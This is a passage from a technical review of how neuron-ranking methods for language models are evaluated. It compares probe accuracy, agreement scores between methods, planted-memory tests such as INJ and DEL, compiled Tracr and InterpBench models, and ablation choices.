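| 70 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

With 30 random neurons, the probe achieves more than two thirds of ridge's improvement over guessing (0.31 out of 0.45). With 100, it achieves seven eighths. An accuracy of 0.92 could come here from either 30 neurons chosen with Probeless or 100 chosen at random. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a ranking unless the same probe has also been tested on an equal number of random neurons.

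Fan and colleagues took the random neurons' success as a sign that the probe memorises the task. BERT may instead spread information about parts of speech so widely that almost any 30 neurons contain a good deal of it. This would fit Dalvi and colleagues' finding that 85% of neurons were redundant. A control task on the same random neurons would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

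They also concluded that the test favours methods that resemble it, since lasso and ridge, which train linear probes, scored higher than Probeless and IoU. The evidence for this comes mostly from ridge, because lasso's lead over Probeless is 0.01 at 30 and 50 neurons and disappears at 70. A linear probe's accuracy is the right measure if the claim is that a linear probe can best predict the concept from these neurons. The resemblance becomes a bias when a researcher takes the result to show which neurons "really" represent past-tense verbs.

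### Scoring methods by their agreement

Fan and colleagues turned to voting theory for a test that needed neither ground truth nor a probe. They hypothesised that neurons found by several methods are more informative than neurons found by only one. They therefore treated each method as a voter whose ballot is its list of the top *s* neurons for a concept. Ordinary measures of rank correlation require all lists to contain the same neurons, but two methods' top-*s* lists usually differ. Comparing full rankings of all 768 neurons would avoid this problem, but the order among neurons unrelated to the concept is mostly noise.

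The simpler of their two scores, AvgOverlap, is a method's average IoU with the other methods. This is the same ratio that the IoU method uses, but here the two sets are lists of neurons:

AvgOverlap(*i*) = 1/(*M* − 1) Σ |*S*ᵢ ∩ *S*ⱼ| / |*S*ᵢ ∪ *S*ⱼ|

*S*ᵢ is method *i*'s list, *M* is the number of methods, and the sum runs over all methods *j* other than *i*.

The second score, NeuronVote, accounts for the order within each list. A neuron gets *s* points for a first place, *s* − 1 for a second and so on down to one point for the last place. The neurons with the most total points from all methods except the one being graded form a consensus list. NeuronVote is the IoU between this list and the graded method's own.

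Here are four invented methods, each with its top three neurons in order:

| Method | Top three neurons | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 2, 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| X | 2, 1, 4 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Y | 1, 3, 5 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Z | 6, 7, 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

W and X share two neurons out of four distinct ones, so their IoU is 0.5. W and Y also have an IoU of 0.5, and W and Z share no neurons, so W's AvgOverlap is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.33. For W's NeuronVote, neuron 1 gets two points from X and three from Y, neuron 2 gets three from X, and neuron 6 gets three from Z. No other neuron gets more than two points, so the consensus list is 1, 2 and 6. W has two of these, and the two lists contain four distinct neurons, so its NeuronVote is 0.5. Neuron 6 made the consensus list on the vote of a single method, which can happen when there are few voters and a first place earns many points.

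### What Fan and colleagues found

Fan and colleagues compared the six methods described above (Probeless, IoU, lasso, ridge, LCA and the Gaussian method) on output coordinates of three models: BERT, RoBERTa (a 2019 version of BERT with improved training) and XLM-R. The concepts were 20 parts of speech, ten tags for phrases such as noun phrases, and three tags for meaning, including the present tense. For every concept and layer, they took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and averaged the scores.

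These are the overall results for parts of speech in BERT:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.021 |

All six methods agree with each other far more than chance would produce, but they also disagree a good deal. In BERT, the closest pairs were Probeless and LCA, which overlapped by up to 66%, and LCA and lasso, which overlapped by up to 64%. Probeless and lasso reached 55% in the first layer, Probeless and IoU never exceeded 30%, and ridge overlapped with every other method by at most 29%. Fan and colleagues write in the abstract that the methods share over 60% of their rankings, but that figure describes only the closest pairs. In the introduction, they attribute it to the best-performing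 methods.

The 66% and the 0.269 may not be in the same units. AvgOverlap is an IoU, but the paper defines the overlap of a pair as an intersection, which suggests that the 66% is a share of the list. Two lists of length *s* with an IoU of *x* have 2*sx*/(1 + *x*) neurons in common. With an average IoU of 0.269, Probeless therefore shares at most about 42% of its list with the typical other method. The limit rises to 64% in RoBERTa, where its AvgOverlap reached 0.474 in two of the layers, and to 61% in XLM-R, where it peaked at 0.441. So the 66% figure is roughly right for the best method in some layers of these two models, but not for neuron ranking methods in general.

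The results also depend on the layer. These are NeuronVote scores for parts of speech in a middle layer and the last one:

| Method | BERT 6 | BERT 12 | RoBERTa 6 | RoBERTa 12 | XLM-R 6 | XLM-R 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.497 |
| LCA | 0.544 | 0.391 | 0.495 | 0.380 | 0.531 | 0.373 |
| Lasso | 0.545 | 0.395 | 0.453 | 0.350 | 0.471 | 0.267 |
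| Ridge | 0.405 | 0.360 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.455 |
| IoU | 0.380 | 0.348 | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.320 | 0.344 |
| Gaussian | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.135 | 0.153 |

Fan and colleagues state that Probeless scores highest across all layers and models. For parts of speech, this is true of RoBERTa and XLM-R, but in BERT, their appendix shows LCA ahead in nine of the 13 layers (counting the input embeddings as layer 0). LCA leads by at most 0.034 in those layers, while Probeless leads by more than 0.1 in the last layer, so it would be more accurate to call Probeless the steadiest method.

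LCA and lasso agree much less with other methods in the last layer, while ridge's agreement holds steady or increases in RoBERTa and XLM-R. Fan and colleagues suggest that the last layers of those two models contain many highly correlated neurons, which would suit ridge. If so, the drop doesn't necessarily mean that lasso selects worse neurons there. Lasso can choose arbitrarily among highly correlated neurons, so it can miss the ones other methods select but find others that are equally good.

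Some of the AvgOverlap figures for the last layer may be wrong. In the appendix, BERT and XLM-R have identical values to three decimal places for Probeless, LCA, lasso, the Gaussian method and random choice. A copying error seems more likely than coincidence. The NeuronVote figures differ, as one would expect.

Antverg and Belinkov had earlier compared top-100 lists from three methods, with similar results. Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 share 100²/768 ≈ 13 on average, and three share 100³/768² ≈ 1.7. The real lists shared more neurons than these averages for every combination of language, attribute and layer. Probeless and the linear probe usually overlapped most, so their close match is not limited to Fan and colleagues' set-up.

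### Whether agreement is evidence of being right

Agreement between methods is good evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three methods each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a neuron belongs on the list. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of the methods are the same, they always form the majority, which is then right only 70% of the time.

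Fan and colleagues recognised that if some of the methods always produce nearly identical rankings, they form a "lobby" that can skew the result and lower the score of any method that differs. They proposed including many methods with different theoretical foundations and using pairwise comparisons to spot lobbies. They also argued that their scores don't simply reward similarity. Probeless, LCA and lasso scored highest, even though Probeless, unlike the other two, trains no probe. Probeless and IoU agreed rather little, even though both work directly from activations.

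But methods that look different can be mathematically close. Lasso, ridge and LCA, which are half of the voting methods, all train the same linear probe with different penalties. A very strong penalty also brings lasso's first choice of neuron close to that of Probeless, and Fan and colleagues' penalty was a thousand times the one Dalvi and colleagues used for LCA. Some of the agreement between Probeless, lasso and LCA may therefore come from the penalty. Repeating the comparison with weaker penalties would test this.

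The choice of voters can change which method scores higher. In their appendix, Fan and colleagues compared Probeless with LCA using all 15 possible combinations of the other four methods as voters. Probeless scored higher in 12 and LCA in the other three, all of which included lasso, the method most closely related to LCA. With lasso as the only voter, LCA scored 0.516 and Probeless 0.449.

The same problem affects new methods. Fan and colleagues used MeanSelect, their rescaled version of Probeless, to show how one could evaluate a new method, and treated its high scores as a measure of confidence in it. In layer 6 of BERT, MeanSelect had an AvgOverlap of 0.374, compared with 0.303 for Probeless. One likely reason is that Probeless voted on MeanSelect but could not vote on itself. A researcher could therefore raise a new method's score by making it resemble one already in the pool.

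Even methods with unrelated formulas can share an error if they all use the same labelled words. Fan and colleagues compared past-tense verbs with a random sample of all other words, so all six methods might give a high rank to a neuron that is active on every verb, not just those in the past tense. Adding a seventh method would not help if it used the same data, however different its formula.

A shared bias toward neurons with large activations could have a similar effect. Antverg and Belinkov found that Probeless's top-100 lists for XLM-R overlapped at least as much as chance would predict for every pair of attribute-language combinations, even for unrelated attributes in different languages. They suggested that some neurons encode several attributes. Another possible reason is that Probeless tends to rank neurons with large activations highly, and these may be the same neurons whatever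 the attribute.

Random choice is too easy a baseline to detect this. Any preference the methods share will produce more agreement than chance, even if it has nothing to do with the concept. The low score of random choice therefore doesn't imply, as Fan and colleagues argue it does, that the real methods all find important neurons to some degree. A better baseline would borrow Hewitt and Liang's idea and run all six methods on words with random labels. With such labels, the difference in averages is pure noise, which is larger for neurons whose activations vary more. Probeless and a strongly penalised lasso would then probably still pick many of the same neurons, even though the labels represent no concept. Only agreement above that level would be evidence in favour of the neurons selected for a real concept.

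A method can also be right when the others are wrong, and it would then score low. In the invented example, method Z scores zero on both measures. It would do so even if neurons 6, 7 and 8 were the only correct ones. It would also score zero if they were exact copies of neurons 1, 2 and 3, which would make Z and W equally right. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a method that finds entirely different neurons would score low, but they consider this "more theoretical than practical" as long as the voters are numerous and diverse.

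Fan and colleagues' own results make it look more practical than that. The Gaussian method agreed least with the others, with an AvgOverlap of 0.086 in BERT. Yet for small sets of neurons, Antverg and Belinkov's linear probe was most accurate when it used the Gaussian ranking. The low agreement could also arise without any fault in the ranking, because the Gaussian method's greedy selection skips copies of neurons it has already chosen, while Probeless and IoU include them. Fan and colleagues regard the low score as consistent with the earlier finding that the Gaussian method memorises, but Antverg and Belinkov attributed memorisation to the Gaussian probe and explicitly not to its ranking. Antverg and Belinkov's interventions support Fan and colleagues' doubts better, because the Gaussian ranking also did worst overall in them.

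Accuracy and agreement also conflict on ridge. It had the highest accuracy at every number of neurons, but in BERT it agreed with the other methods much less than Probeless, LCA and lasso did. Fan and colleagues suggest that ridge's top neurons may be correlated and redundant, and so may not have the most predictive power. That seems inconsistent with ridge's accuracy of 0.95 from 30 neurons, the best in their table. These two tests can't determine whether the accuracy test overrates ridge because the test and ridge both use linear probes, or the agreement scores underrate ridge because it finds good neurons that the other methods miss.

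Polysemantic neurons are another gap. Fan and colleagues note that none of the six methods is explicitly designed to find them, and that their scores don't distinguish between types of neuron. A neuron that responds to both past-tense verbs and the names of chemicals can get votes from every method for the first concept, and those votes won't show that it also responds to the second.

Agreement among these six methods also cannot show that the model uses a neuron. The methods work only from activations and labels, so all six could select a neuron with no outgoing weights, and a probe trained on that neuron could still be accurate.

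## Ground truth by construction: models whose relevant neurons are known

Researchers can create ground truth by deciding in advance which neurons will perform a function. They can train a few chosen neurons of an existing language model to store new information, or build a small transformer from parts with known functions. They then score a method by the share of the correct neurons, or other components, that it finds, so they don't have to approximate the ground truth with a probe or a vote among methods.

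### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted sentences in two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Their neurons are hidden units of the feed-forward network. The test, which they call INJ, has five steps:

1. Take a sentence that the model cannot have seen. Chang and colleagues used 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text.
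2. Choose 1% or 0.1% of all hidden units at random, across all layers.
3. Train only these neurons' outgoing vectors (what each adds to its layer's output) on the sentence and leave every other weight as it was. Stop when the loss falls below 0.05, at which point the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 95% on average.
4. Run each method on the altered model and the sentence, and take its top *k*% of neurons in every layer.
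5. Compute the share of the planted neurons that the method selected.

If Γ is the set of planted neurons and Γ̂ the set of selected ones, this share is

Recall@*k*% = |Γ ∩ Γ̂| / |Γ|

Each sentence gets a fresh copy of the model and a new random choice of neurons, and the final score is the average over sentences. The number of planted neurons varies a good deal with the size of the model:

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Planted at 1% | Planted at 0.1% |
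|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 12 | 3,072 | 369 | 37 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 48 | 6,400 | 3,072 | 307 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 3,277 | 328 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 5,243 | 524 |

In GPT-2 with 0.1% planted, a method that finds 20 of the 37 neurons therefore has a recall of 54%.

The neurons' incoming weights, which determine when they are active, don't change, so a planted neuron hasn't learned to detect the sentence. The only change is in what it contributes when it is active.

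This makes the ground truth slightly unreliable. If a neuron's activation stays near zero throughout the sentence, its vector adds almost nothing, whatever training does to it. A method that correctly leaves this neuron out still loses recall. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some planted neurons may not contribute. They tried the smaller injection size partly because a model with fewer trainable neurons is more likely to need them all.

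### The five methods

Chang and colleagues tested five ways of scoring neurons:

- Activations multiplies the absolute value of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing vector, and averages this over the tokens of the text.
- Zero-Out ablates one neuron at a time by setting it to zero, and measures how much worse the model then predicts the text.
- Integrated gradients (IG) is the attribution method that Li and colleagues used to find "truth neurons". The baseline here is zero, and the output is the probability of the correct next token.
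- Slimming multiplies every neuron by its own adjustable number *m*, which starts at 1 and can fall to 0. It then looks for the values that minimise ℓ + λ Σ *m*, where ℓ measures how badly the model predicts the text and λ sets the pressure to switch neurons off. A neuron's score is its final *m*.
- Hard Concrete works in a similar way but pushes each multiplier close to either 0 or 1. Chang and colleagues added it because Slimming leaves most multipliers somewhere in between, whereas the eventual choice is to keep a neuron or remove it.

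Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning, which shrinks models by removing parts they don't need. Both adjust all neurons together, while the other three methods score each neuron separately.

The five methods include none of the six that Fan and colleagues compared. Those six need many tokens with a concept and many without it, but INJ plants a single text, so its results do not test Probeless, IoU or the linear probes.

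The methods differ widely in running time. For one text in Pythia 6.9B, Activations took about 0.3 seconds, Slimming 12 seconds, Hard Concrete a minute, IG 43 minutes and Zero-Out 8.5 hours. Chang and colleagues therefore did not run Zero-Out on that model.

### How many planted neurons the methods found

These are the recall scores, in per cent, with 0.1% of neurons planted. The first number in each cell is for selecting 0.1% of neurons and the second for selecting 0.5%:

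| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 / 93.7 | 47.5 / 68.0 | 48.5 / 86.7 | 46.4 / 82.3 |
| Slimming | 58.9 / 94.4 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 48.5 / 71.0 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 / 90.9 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | not run |
| IG | 53.5 / 84.8 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 29.3 / 39.6 |
| Activations | 11.1 / 51.5 | 7.5 / 30.6 | 21.6 / 52.5 | 34.0 / 59.5 |

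With 1% planted, the numbers are for selecting 1% and 5%:

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 / 87.4 | 29.7 / 48.1 | 34.3 / 72.1 | 36.8 / 76.4 |
| Slimming | 48.1 / 80.7 | 19.3 / 41.1 | 37.0 / 61.5 | 39.9 / 66.5 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 / 53.8 | 4.1 / 13.7 | 10.6 / 21.4 | not run |
| IG | 20.5 / 49.9 | 4.3 / 13.3 | 11.6 / 23.9 | 12.8 / 27.2 |
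| Activations | 3.0 / 13.3 | 2.1 / 12.0 | 7.8 / 30.5 | 7.9 / 27.3 |

Selecting 0.5% of neurons at random finds, on average, 0.5% of the planted ones, and likewise for other percentages. All five methods beat random selection, and the two pruning methods beat the other three in every column. Chang and colleagues compared each pruning method with IG in 24 settings (four models, two injection sizes and three values of *k*). Slimming was significantly better in all 24 and Hard Concrete in 23. Repeating the test on GPT-2 with other random neurons, or with about twice as many sentences, barely changed the results.

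Recall ignores wrong selections, so the second number in each cell makes the methods look more accurate than they are. When a method selects five times as many neurons as Chang and colleagues planted, at least four in five of its selections are wrong. Even with 94.4% recall in GPT-2, only about 19% of the neurons Slimming selected were planted.

The first number has the opposite problem, because even a perfect method could not reach 100%. The planted neurons are spread unevenly across layers, but the methods must select the same number from each. In GPT-2 with 0.1% of neurons planted, they select three per layer, and a perfect method would on average find a little under 80% of the 37 planted neurons. When Chang and colleagues let the methods select from all layers at once, recall mostly fell. All the methods gave higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers and so selected hardly any from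 the upper ones.

Chang and colleagues say that Zero-Out and IG outperform Activations overall. This is true of the two GPT-2 models, but with 0.1% planted, Activations beat IG on both Pythia models at all three values of *k*. Activations beat IG in nine of the 24 settings.

Activations does surprisingly well, given that planting doesn't change a neuron's incoming weights. One possible reason is that training causes planted neurons in early layers to activate planted neurons in later ones. Another is that the score includes the length of the outgoing vector, which training does change. If training lengthens the planted vectors, Activations could rank those neurons highly partly because of their length, which would reflect recent training more than memory. Ranking neurons by vector length alone, without running the model on any text, would test this.

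### Removing text that a model memorised by itself

INJ does not show whether the methods can find the neurons that hold a text memorised in ordinary training. No one knows which neurons those are, so Chang and colleagues devised a second test, DEL, which measures what the model forgets when they set the selected neurons to zero.

They first collected texts that each model could reproduce almost word for word. They gave each of the two Pythia models 32 tokens from its training data and checked whether it could produce the next 48. After dropping near-duplicates and repetitive passages, they had 505 texts for each model. Few passages from public collections passed the same check with GPT-2 XL, so they searched by hand and found 105, including famous quotations, poems, the signs of the zodiac and the MIT software licence.

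For each text, they took a method's top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons in every layer and set them to zero, excluding the bottom layer because ablating it damages the memory of all texts. They then measured the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly, giving it the true preceding text each time so that one mistake couldn't affect later predictions. A good selection should remove the model's memory of the target text but not of the others.

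Each cell gives the fall in accuracy on the target text and then the average fall on the other memorised texts, both in percentage points:

| Method | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% | GPT-2 XL, 0.5% | Pythia 2.8B, 0.1% | Pythia 2.8B, 0.5% | Pythia 6.9B, 0.1% | Pythia 6.9B, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.6 / 2.4 | 57.1 / 4.8 | 29.0 / 3.7 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 29.2 / 3.8 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 30.5 / 3.5 | 57.8 / 6.4 | 17.4 / 3.3 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 24.1 / 4.2 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
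| Zero-Out | 29.8 / 3.1 | 46.1 / 4.8 | 14.8 / 1.1 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not run | not run |
| IG | 25.8 / 2.2 | 40.8 / 3.4 | 16.7 / 0.9 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 16.9 / 2.3 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 14.8 / 3.0 | 29.5 / 4.7 | 13.0 / 3.1 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 2.5 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

All five methods select neurons that matter far more to the target than to other texts, while random neurons matter little to either. Ablating the selected neurons also preserves general language ability. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was between 5 and 11 on ordinary passages before the ablation, and no method raised it by more than 0.6.

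The methods that erase the target best also damage other texts more, which Chang and colleagues describe as a trade-off. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating 0.5% of neurons using Hard Concrete's ranking lowers the score on the other texts by 14.7 points, compared with 4.9 for IG.

Some of that trade-off comes from comparing methods at the same number of neurons. Hard Concrete with 0.1% of neurons erases nearly as much as IG with 0.5%, so one can also compare their damage at similar levels of forgetting. In that comparison, IG is clearly more specific only in Pythia 2.8B, with a loss of 2.1 points on other texts against 3.7 for Hard Concrete. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete does slightly less damage per point of forgetting.

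Zero-Out measures the exact effect of setting a single neuron to zero, but DEL removes hundreds of neurons together, so Zero-Out can miss neurons that matter in this test. If either of two neurons can compensate for the loss of the other, removing one changes little, so both get a low score, although removing both could erase the text.

### Why some other texts suffer

The damage to other texts tended to fall on similar ones. When Chang and colleagues ablated the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one postal address in GPT-2 XL, the model also lost accuracy on other addresses. Ablating the neurons for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible also lowered accuracy on the others. The neurons selected for the order of the zodiac signs and for the order of the planets included a small shared set. The other methods produced confusion among similar groups of texts.

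Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods may be too crude to separate the neurons for one poem from those for another, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could separate them. Famous quotations often appear together on web pages, which might have led the model to store them together. DEL cannot distinguish between these explanations. INJ as they ran it cannot either, because each altered model holds only one planted sentence. Planting two related sentences in separate neurons of the same model would at least show whether the methods can tell those neurons apart.

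DEL also assumes that a model has stored any text it can reproduce. *Guess or Recall?*, a 2025 study of three Pythia models, including both sizes used in DEL, found that the models reproduce a significant share of such texts by guessing from general patterns of language. The study looked for memorisation in attention weights, on the grounds that attention links the start of a passage to its continuation. Chang and colleagues searched only the feed-forward network, so DEL does not test how well a method identifies what attention contributes.

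### Where the two tests agree

In Chang and colleagues' tables, the INJ and DEL rankings of the five methods are similar but not identical, although the paper concludes that the order is the same. The two pruning methods take the top two places in both tests, though their order sometimes changes. In both tests, Zero-Out and IG are close in GPT-2 XL, usually with Zero-Out ahead, and IG is ahead in Pythia 2.8B. The clear difference is Activations, which in the Pythia models beats IG at finding neurons when 0.1% are planted but erases less of the target than IG in every DEL setting.

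The agreement between DEL and INJ on the pruning methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar tests would be. DEL alone might favour these methods, because they learn which neurons the model can switch off and DEL then switches neurons off. Linear probes gave ridge and lasso a similar advantage in Fan and colleagues' accuracy test. INJ doesn't have this bias, because it compares a list of neurons with a known list and removes nothing.

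### Transformers compiled from a program

One can also write out an algorithm and convert it into a transformer, instead of adding to an existing model. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to what attention and feed-forward layers can do. It traces the program's operations and lists the values each can produce. It then turns each operation into a hand-designed attention or feed-forward block, arranges the blocks in layers and fills in the weight matrices without any training.

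Every variable in the program gets its own coordinates in the vector that passes from layer to layer. A numerical variable takes up one coordinate, and a categorical variable takes up one for each possible value. Each output coordinate therefore has a correct label.

One of Lindner and colleagues' examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The model has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input tokens, their positions and a constant, and the other two hold the variables *is_x* and *frac_prevs*. The first feed-forward layer checks whether each token is an "x" and writes the answer to *is_x*. The next attention layer averages *is_x* over the positions so far and writes the result to *frac_prevs*. For the input "x a c x", three of the coordinates then have these values:

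| Coordinate | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *tokens:x* (the input is "x") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *is_x* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *frac_prevs* | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This small model shows the difference between encoded and used information, and we know for certain which neurons are used. After the first feed-forward layer, *tokens:x* and *is_x* are identical, so Probeless and IoU would give them the same score for the concept "the token is x", and ridge would split its weight equally between them. But the later attention layer reads only *is_x*, so zeroing *is_x* at that point would ruin the model's answer, while zeroing *tokens:x* would have no effect.

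Lindner and colleagues suggested using compiled models to test probes, gradient-based attribution and other methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used them to test ACDC, a method that uses interventions to find which components and connections a model needs for a task. Most of the paper's tests were on larger components, but it also ran ACDC on individual neurons in the "fraction of x" model, and the result contained no neurons that the model didn't use. This success was on only one program with 14 coordinates, and according to the appendix that reports it, such a fine-grained view would be intractable for larger transformers.

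Compiled models are also unusually easy to interpret. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each coordinate has a single meaning, so no polysemantic neurons can mislead a method. Lindner and colleagues point out that mixing the coordinates with a rotation would make the models less transparent. This would help test some methods, but it would also remove the ground truth for individual neurons, because each variable would be spread over several of them.

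They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the coordinates into fewer dimensions. The "fraction of x" model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. When they compressed a model that sorts numbers, the new model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs differed from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). It had apparently replaced a variable that took up several coordinates with a single number. Even this limited training changed the model's computation enough that the original program was no longer an exact ground truth.

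### Models trained to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the models in *InterpBench* to get more natural weights, and added penalties to keep each model to a prescribed circuit, meaning the components that carry out a task and the connections between them. InterpBench has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on compiled Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for how GPT-2 works out which of two people a sentence refers to.

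Training relies on interchange interventions. One runs the model on an input *b*, but gives a component the value it would have on another input *s*. Three penalties then apply together:

1. If the component belongs to the circuit, the model's output must change in the way that the same intervention changes the original program's output.
2. If the component doesn't belong to the circuit, the output must stay correct for *b*.
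3. Without any intervention, the output must be correct.

Gupta and colleagues found that models trained with an earlier method, which lacked the second penalty, could pass every test of the circuit even when components outside it also affected the output. They added the penalty and trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of intervention gave the required output every time on held-out data.

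The weights of the resulting models look much more like those of ordinary trained transformers than Tracr's do. In a sample of 11 tasks, ablating the parts ACDC rejected also had effects closer to those in normally trained models than it did in Tracr's models. However, although replacing a component outside the known circuit with its average value had no effect, replacing it with zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, though it also fits a common view that setting components to zero is unreliable.

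InterpBench provides no ground truth for individual neurons. Its components are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the training penalties don't constrain how a layer's hidden units divide the computation. Gupta and colleagues used it to compare five circuit-finding methods. ACDC did best, though the difference between it and a version of integrated gradients was not statistically significant. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components, as the pruning methods in INJ do.

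Masks did better than one-at-a-time ablation in INJ and worse than ACDC's interventions in InterpBench. The comparison is loose, since the methods, components and models all differ. Gupta and colleagues suggest that masks did worse in InterpBench because mask learning depends on gradients, which were very small in their models, perhaps because they had trained the models to perfection. A method's rank can therefore depend on how researchers built the models used to test it.

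### Known text in unknown neurons

*Hubble* (2025) is a suite of models for studying memorisation, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on data that includes deliberately inserted texts. Researchers therefore know which of these texts each model could have memorised, but not where the model stored them, because ordinary training determined that. They could run DEL on these models, knowing more about the training data than Chang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL, but they couldn't compute INJ's recall without a list of the neurons where each text was planted.

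*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* also uses small models whose memorised artefacts are known, including noise and deliberately planted triggers, and compares ways of removing them. It finds a trade-off between speed and effectiveness for most earlier strategies, including those from Chang and colleagues' work. This helps show how useful the methods are for removing text, but not whether they select the right neurons.

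*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a larger benchmark that also measures effects, compared methods on four tasks and five models. Its main score for finding circuits is the area under a curve of how faithfully circuits of increasing size reproduce the model's behaviour. Attribution and mask-learning methods did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. The success of mask learning fits INJ and DEL better than it fits InterpBench. However, a high score shows only that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and if the model has redundant components, several different circuits could be sufficient.

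### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

The main objection to constructed ground truth is that it may make the test too easy. INJ confines a sentence to a small set of neurons by letting only their weights change. In ordinary training, all the weights can change, and nothing confines a text to a few neurons.

INJ's results partly support this objection. When Chang and colleagues spread a sentence over 1% of neurons instead of 0.1%, the methods found a smaller share of the planted neurons, even though a random guess was ten times more likely to be right. In GPT-2 XL, recall fell from 47.5% to 29.7% for Hard Concrete and from 14.3% to 4.1% for Zero-Out. If ordinary training spreads a text over still more neurons, recall could be even lower.

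Chang and colleagues also found signs that memorised text is spread across layers. At 0.1%, DEL removes about 300 neurons across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL. Removing the same number from a single layer erased less of the target, except near the bottom of the model, where it damaged all texts. With the Zero-Out and Activations rankings, removing even five times as many neurons from one layer erased less than removing the original 300 across layers. INJ's planted neurons are also spread over all layers, so the test is realistic in this respect, but its weakness is that it limits how many neurons in each layer can take part.

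Changing the outgoing vectors of 37 random neurons in GPT-2 is enough to store a sentence, so researchers can write information into places where the model would not necessarily have stored it. This supports Chang and colleagues' decision not to judge a method by whether editing the neurons it selects changes the information stored in the model. They cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, who argue that the success of such edits is uncorrelated with how well a method has located the information.

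Lindner and colleagues regard a test on compiled models as a minimum requirement, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on large language models. On this view, success on constructed models is necessary but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well founded, because these models are small, do one task each and, at least in Tracr's case, have none of the overlapping representations that make neurons hard to interpret.

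The claim that a good method must succeed on constructed models is less secure, because the way a model was built can cause a method to fail. Small gradients may have held back mask learning in InterpBench, and Lindner and colleagues concede that a method might rely on a feature of real models that compiled ones lack. INJ puts methods that read activations at a similar disadvantage, because it chooses neurons regardless of when they are active, whereas ordinary training can shape both a neuron's activations and its effects. In GPT-2 XL, the Activations method found about a sixth as many planted neurons as Hard Concrete (7.5% against 47.5%) but erased over two fifths as much naturally memorised text (14.8 points against 34.6). These scales are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a poor score on planted neurons can understate how well a method does on real ones.

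## Testing a ranking by changing the neurons

To test whether a model uses the neurons at the top of a ranking, a researcher changes those neurons' activations partway through the model, lets the remaining layers run as usual and checks whether the output changes. Probe accuracy and agreement between methods cannot show whether the model uses these neurons. The result of the test depends on both which neurons the researcher changes and the values she sets them to.

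### Four replacement values

Suppose the invented neuron 412 has an activation of 3.0 on "walked" in "She walked home", and 1.0 on "walks" in "She walks home". Its average over a large sample of text is 1.6, and on some word in an unrelated sentence it happens to be 2.5. The researcher can then ablate it on "walked" in four ways:

| Ablation | New value | What does the model do if the neuron... |
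|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | contributes nothing? |
| Mean | 1.6 | has its typical value, whatever the input? |
| Resample | 2.5 | carries information about an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | 1.0 | carries the information for the other tense? |

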